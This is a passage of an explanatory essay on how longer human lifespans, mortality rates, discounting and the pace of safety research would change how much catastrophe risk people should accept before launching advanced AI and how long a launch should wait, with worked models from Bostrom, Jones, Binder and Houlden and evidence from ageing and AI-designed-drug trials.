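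College, like safety, is an investment in future years, but most of its returns come in the first few decades. At a 3% discount rate, a 100-year career is already worth 95% as much as an endless one. Huntington's also impairs movement and thinking, so some carriers may have left education because of these symptoms rather than their shorter life expectancy. If more than half of young people already go to college, the elasticity of 1 can't hold for a doubling of life expectancy, because attendance would exceed 100%.

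Life expectancy can also affect people's behavior only if they believe it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011), people at risk of Huntington's who hadn't taken the genetic test were too optimistic about their chances. They had children, saved and worked as if they were healthy, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved differently. The results fit a model in which people hold hopeful beliefs because they enjoy them, even though those beliefs lead to some bad decisions. Long-lived people would have more reason to reduce AI risk, but they might similarly be too optimistic about it because it would be more painful for them to believe in.

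### What a life is worth at different ages

If the number of years a person has left matters, VSL should fall with age. Most studies assume it doesn't, so saving a 60-year-old counts for as much as saving a 40-year-old. Murphy and Topel let it vary with age and find that the value of remaining life reaches about $7 million near age 30, then falls to $5 million at 50 and $2 million by 70.

Murphy and Topel's estimates are weak evidence that people with more time left value safety more. They set the average value of remaining life between ages 25 and 55 to match studies of workers, but the differences between ages come from their model. The model assumes that each future year counts, so the value of remaining life must eventually fall as fewer years remain.

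Murphy and Topel calculate that a year of life is worth over $350,000 at age 50 but less than half of that by 80, because declining health reduces how much people enjoy what they consume. Restoring a 70-year-old to the health and prospects of a 30-year-old would therefore add years and make each one more valuable. On their figures, that person would have at least three times as much to lose. A cure for ageing would thus increase what old people have to lose by far more than the one-third in Jones's example, which starts from a life expectancy of 100 years.

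Poor health doesn't seem to make people value survival less. Murphy and Topel quote a 2000 report by the EPA's scientific advisers, who knew of no published study showing that people with disabilities or chronic illnesses would pay less to live longer. The model fits this because it assumes poor health reduces the benefit of living and the benefit of money by the same proportion.

### Who would want to gamble

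A strong desire to live can still make a dying person eager for a risky AI. In Bostrom's case of a 1,400-year life and a 3% discount rate, someone with one year left would accept a risk of up to 97%, almost three times the limit for someone with 60 years left.

Richer and poorer people also differ in how much AI risk they would accept, but mainly when the AI doesn't lengthen lives. The next table applies Jones's formula with γ = 2 to people at different levels of consumption, assuming the AI raises everyone's consumption growth from 2% to 10%.

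| Consumption compared with the US average | v | Highest acceptable risk for growth alone | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 10% | 33% |
| Average | 6 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Double | 13 | 2.4% | 27% |
| Ten times | 69 | 0.5% | 25% |

In exchange for growth alone, the poorest people in the table would accept about 20 times as much risk as the richest. When AI also halves mortality, the difference shrinks to about a third, because rich people want to go on living as much as anyone else.

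That near-agreement would disappear if rich people got life extension first. Someone who already expects 200 years of life and consumes twice the average would accept a risk of about 2% for faster growth. Someone who consumes half the average and is still waiting for the treatment would accept a 33% risk for an AI that provided both faster growth and the treatment. The people with the most influence over AI policy could then have the least to gain from taking a risk.

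Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average years remaining but doesn't close it, so their people still have less time to wait on average.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to whoever is worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. This depends on whether we count the years people have left, which makes the old worse off, or the years they have already had, which makes the young worse off. Bostrom rejects the second measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, it seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a better claim to it just because they have lived fewer years.

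These figures describe what would be in people's own interest, which may differ from what they want. An old woman might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and they might prefer to hurry for her sake. Bostrom expects such concerns to roughly cancel out. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which could easily matter more than their age or income.

Bostrom also worries about who makes the decision. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few more decades. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to delay will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single company, country or international body were in control. If those in control had already stopped ageing, they would never become impatient because of old age.

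## Would life extension come before the riskiest AI, and how long should launch then wait?

People who expect to live for centuries may be more careful with AI, but their caution matters only if life extension arrives before the decision to launch dangerous AI.

Medicine could lengthen lives before anyone launches an AI that might kill everyone. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would then accept a risk of up to 4.3% for faster growth. Alternatively, one launch could bring both the life-extending treatments and most of the danger. People would decide on that launch while their lives were still short, and the same planner would accept a risk of up to 29.0%. Any caution that came with longer lives would come only after the launch. There could also be several risky launches, with an early one lengthening lives and people becoming more careful about later ones.

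Life extension and the riskiest AI could arrive in overlapping stages. Bostrom notes that AI may launch through gradual releases and adoption rather than at a specific moment. A developer could also use an advanced system for medical research under tight restrictions before releasing it widely, so AI could lengthen people's lives before most of its danger arrived.

### Can medicine get there first?

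Bostrom doubts that medicine will cut mortality quickly before superintelligence arrives. Most deaths today are from old age or other medical problems, so AI could lower the death rate fast only through new treatments. These treatments would have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If mortality does change suddenly around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise, because nearly superintelligent systems could spread biological weapons or help start a major war. He finds a medical breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

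Leaders of AI companies expect powerful AI to make medical progress much faster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Both have a commercial interest in making such predictions. Even if Amodei is right, longer lives would come several years after powerful AI, so life extension would come before the riskiest AI only if that AI launched later still.

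Demographers have found little sign that lives are about to become much longer without such help. In a 2024 article in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019 in the countries where people live longest. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 in this century unless someone found a way to slow ageing itself. Their data are good evidence against large gains from treating one disease after another, but provide little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

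According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI helped to design had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Typical FDA figures cited by the tracker show that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so only 6% or 7% of those that enter trials pass all three. The phases take roughly two to seven years altogether.

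One AI-designed drug, rentosertib, has shown hints of an effect on ageing. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, in a final-phase trial. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) describes an analysis of blood from 42 people in an earlier trial. Researchers applied six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate biological age from proteins, and all six gave younger results for patients who took the drug. In one dosing group, the clocks that estimate a person's age showed a drop of 2.7 to 3.5 years after four weeks, but the apparent improvement then stopped growing. Every participant had lung disease, so healthier lungs alone might explain the change, and a 12-week study can't show that anyone will live longer.

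A more direct attempt to reverse ageing began in June 2026, when doctors treated the first participant in a trial of cellular reprogramming (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The therapy, ER-100, carries three genes into the eye to return damaged nerve cells to a more youthful state. Patients switch the genes on by taking an antibiotic. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) gives the first results, from three people with glaucoma. After 56 days, two showed signs of improved vision and none had reported a serious side effect. The trial will include at most 18 people.

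Even if ER-100 works, treating an eye is much easier than rejuvenating a body. According to 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), ER-100's maker is working on one age-related disease at a time and regards whole-body treatment as a distant goal. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing at the University of Washington, sees great potential in the method but thinks the chance of catastrophic side effects is high at this stage. Cells that are reprogrammed too far could form tumours. There is less evidence for other treatments. Fattorini's *Life-extending peptides are likely not around the corner* (2026) reports that experts are still waiting for long-term mortality data on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take to try to live longer.

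Trials would delay a powerful drug less than a weak one. Suppose 3,000 older volunteers have a 2% chance of dying each year, and half of them take a new drug. If it halves their death rate, researchers should detect the effect in about a year and a half. If it cuts the rate by only a fifth, they would need more than a decade. Trials might therefore confirm a cure for ageing quickly, but someone must first discover it, and companies must then make enough for everyone.

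On this evidence, much longer lives will probably come before the launch of superintelligence only if superintelligence is decades away, or if developers hold it back while using it for medicine. If companies launch it within ten years, most people's lifespans will probably still be close to today's.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's go/no-go model compared launching now with never launching. He also models how long to wait if safety researchers can use the time to lower the risk. In this model, people choose a launch date, and some of them die before it arrives.

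Let p₀ be the one-time catastrophe risk δ if the launch were today. Safety progress lowers it by a constant percentage each year, so the risk after t years is p₀·e^(−rt). The letter r now stands for safety progress, and ρ for the discount rate. Progress of 10% a year gives r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Mortality is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Without discounting, the expected years of life are

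E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait for the launch. The second is the number of years they live after it, multiplied by the chance that they live to see it and survive it.

To find the best date, let P be the risk at some moment and consider waiting one more year. People who live through it gain that year, and the risk falls by rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years of life. But a share m₀ of people die, and each loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years they could have expected from a launch. Society should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

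1 + rP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Solving for P gives the risk at launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to that level:

t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already below that level, society should launch at once. Society should wait longer to launch a more dangerous AI, but the risk at launch is the same as for a safer one, because p₀ does not appear in the formula for P.

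Suppose the risk starts at 20%, safety progress is 10% a year, and a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, so m₁ = 1/1400. Lower mortality before the launch then makes a large difference:

| Mortality before launch (m₀) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 0.7 years | 19% | 80% |
| 1/80 | 6.6 years | 10% | 83% |
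| 1/400 | 24 years | 1.7% | 93% |

The first wait matches the 8.1 months in Bostrom's results, and the other figures are new calculations using his formula. Halving mortality roughly halves the risk people should accept at launch. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, halving it takes 6.6 years, so the best wait grows by about six years.

If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom finds that people should wait longer when safety improves at a moderate rate than when it improves very slowly or very quickly. They should launch immediately if it improves by 1% a year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it improves by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it improves by 90%, because the safety work is soon done.

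### Which deaths count

Setting m₀ to 1/40 makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom chooses this value to give people 40 more years on average, but it implies that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they grow old.

The best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment. With a death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the best wait in the same example is about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 6% instead of 19%. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate among people now alive would rise a little during those years. Correcting the assumed death rate adds more to the wait than halving mortality does in the table.

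Medicine could also justify a longer wait without giving anyone centuries of life. In rich countries, an adult's risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a drug that halved death rates at all ages would add only about eight years to life expectancy. But it would halve the number of people who die during the wait. If the death rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4%, the best wait would rise from 11 years to about 18.

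An earlier timing model by Damon Binder (2021) counts only the survival of humanity. Its rule, as Bostrom summarizes it, is to launch when the proportional gain in safety from waiting another year has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk again falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years. The model leaves out ordinary mortality, so a cure for ageing wouldn't change the wait. Longer lives make people more patient only if they were hurrying to save existing people from ordinary death.

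### Waiting for a cure that may not come

People could also have reason to delay launch even before any treatment exists. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that within five years medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for a much safer AI would then mean five years at today's death rate and 45 years at about a tenth of it. That carries about the same risk of dying as waiting 9.5 years at today's rate, so many people would live to see the launch.

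He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though even a modest chance affects the best date. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that medicine cures ageing for everyone and gives people the same lifespans a successful AI would. In a model that counts only years of life, they would then have no reason to launch. Before the cure arrives, the chance of it has the same effect on the decision as extra safety progress, and the risk at launch becomes

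P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + h).

With Bostrom's mortality rates and the same 20% starting risk, the effect is as follows:

| Yearly chance of a cure | Chance within ten years | Best wait if no cure arrives | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.7 years | 19% |
| 2% | 18% | 2.0 years | 16% |
| 5% | 39% | 3.8 years | 13% |
| 10% | 63% | 6.1 years | 11% |

These new calculations optimistically assume that a cure for ageing would reach the whole world at once. They still show that life extension doesn't have to be certain to come before the riskiest AI to affect how long launch should wait. Someone who thinks medicine has a 40% chance of curing ageing within a decade should wait three years longer to launch than someone who thinks it has no chance.

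### When safety progress slows down

In Bostrom's fuller model, the pace of safety work changes over time. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. Progress slows later as the easy improvements run out. The model also discounts the future at 3% a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and gives each extra year of life slightly less value than the one before.

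In his first scenario, such a system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that. The best pauses are:

| Risk at the start | Mortality stays at 1/40 | Mortality falls to 1/1400 | Mortality falls to 1/1400 and the discount rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
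| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when safety progress slows, after 1.3 or 6.3 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the first 1.3 years cut the risk to about 26%. The next five years cut it only to 20%, and extending the pause to 14.9 years cuts it to 17%. Even people who have become much more patient gain little from waiting once safety research is this slow.

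Discounting is the other reason the effect is often modest. With mortality of 2.5% and a discount rate of 3%, the value of a future launch shrinks by 5.5% for each year of delay. Cutting mortality by 97%, to 1/1400, lowers that figure only to about 3.1%, or to 1.6% if the discount rate is 1.5%. But a lower discount rate alone wouldn't produce a long wait. If mortality stayed at 2.5%, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be about a year and a half.

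Higher mortality would shorten some of these pauses. If mortality doubled to 1/20, perhaps because other AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. At a starting risk of 50%, it would stay at 1.3 years.

If society can also choose how fast to develop the system, Bostrom often finds it best to build it quickly and then pause before launch, when each month of safety work achieves most. In one scenario, where development would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20%, he finds it best to build the system immediately and launch it after 1.3 years. That plan leaves less time for medical advances to come first, unless developers use the unreleased system to find treatments during the pause. His calculations with lower mortality don't include the option of speeding up development, so they can't show whether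 doing so would still be best for people who already live long lives.

Safety tests can replace a fixed launch date. In another version, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch soon after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In the first scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both cases because developers wait longest to launch the systems that look most dangerous.

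A leading developer can pause alone only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. In his first scenario, a pause of under four months would cut a 50% risk to about 35%. Longer lives might justify pauses of 6 or 15 years, but governments would have to agree to them and enforce the agreement. Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat, work might move into military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

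### If nobody died while waiting

Once nobody is dying, the only reason left to launch in these models is that AI would make life better. Bostrom's formula then becomes simple. With q₀ and q₁ as the quality of life before and after the launch, the risk at launch is

P = (1 − q₀/q₁)·ρ/(ρ + r).

If AI would make life twice as good, the discount rate is 3% and safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, society should launch when the risk has fallen to 11%. Starting from 20%, that takes 5.6 years. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the wait doubles to 11 years and the risk at launch is 6%. If AI would make life ten times as good, someone who discounts at 3% would launch almost immediately. These figures leave out the slightly lower value of later years.

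Once ordinary deaths have ended, someone who doesn't discount the future at all would never launch, because a year's delay takes nothing from people who have endless years ahead of them. The argument for launching then depends on impatience, which is a much weaker reason to risk everyone's life than preventing the 62 million deaths that now happen each year.

In Jones's model, society switches on a growth-raising AI for a limited time. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to study what society loses when benefits are delayed. It adds 2% annual growth without AI and lets society pause to make the AI safer. The added growth alone weakens the case for AI. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, it reduces the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

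Houlden then considers a six-month pause before using an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, and assumes the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and when it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4%. The model counts the harm from slower growth but not the people who die of old age during the pause, so its results fit a society that has already solved ageing better than they fit ours.

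When people could choose the length of the pause, Houlden's original results included a 5-year pause that cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for these results. The code had sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.
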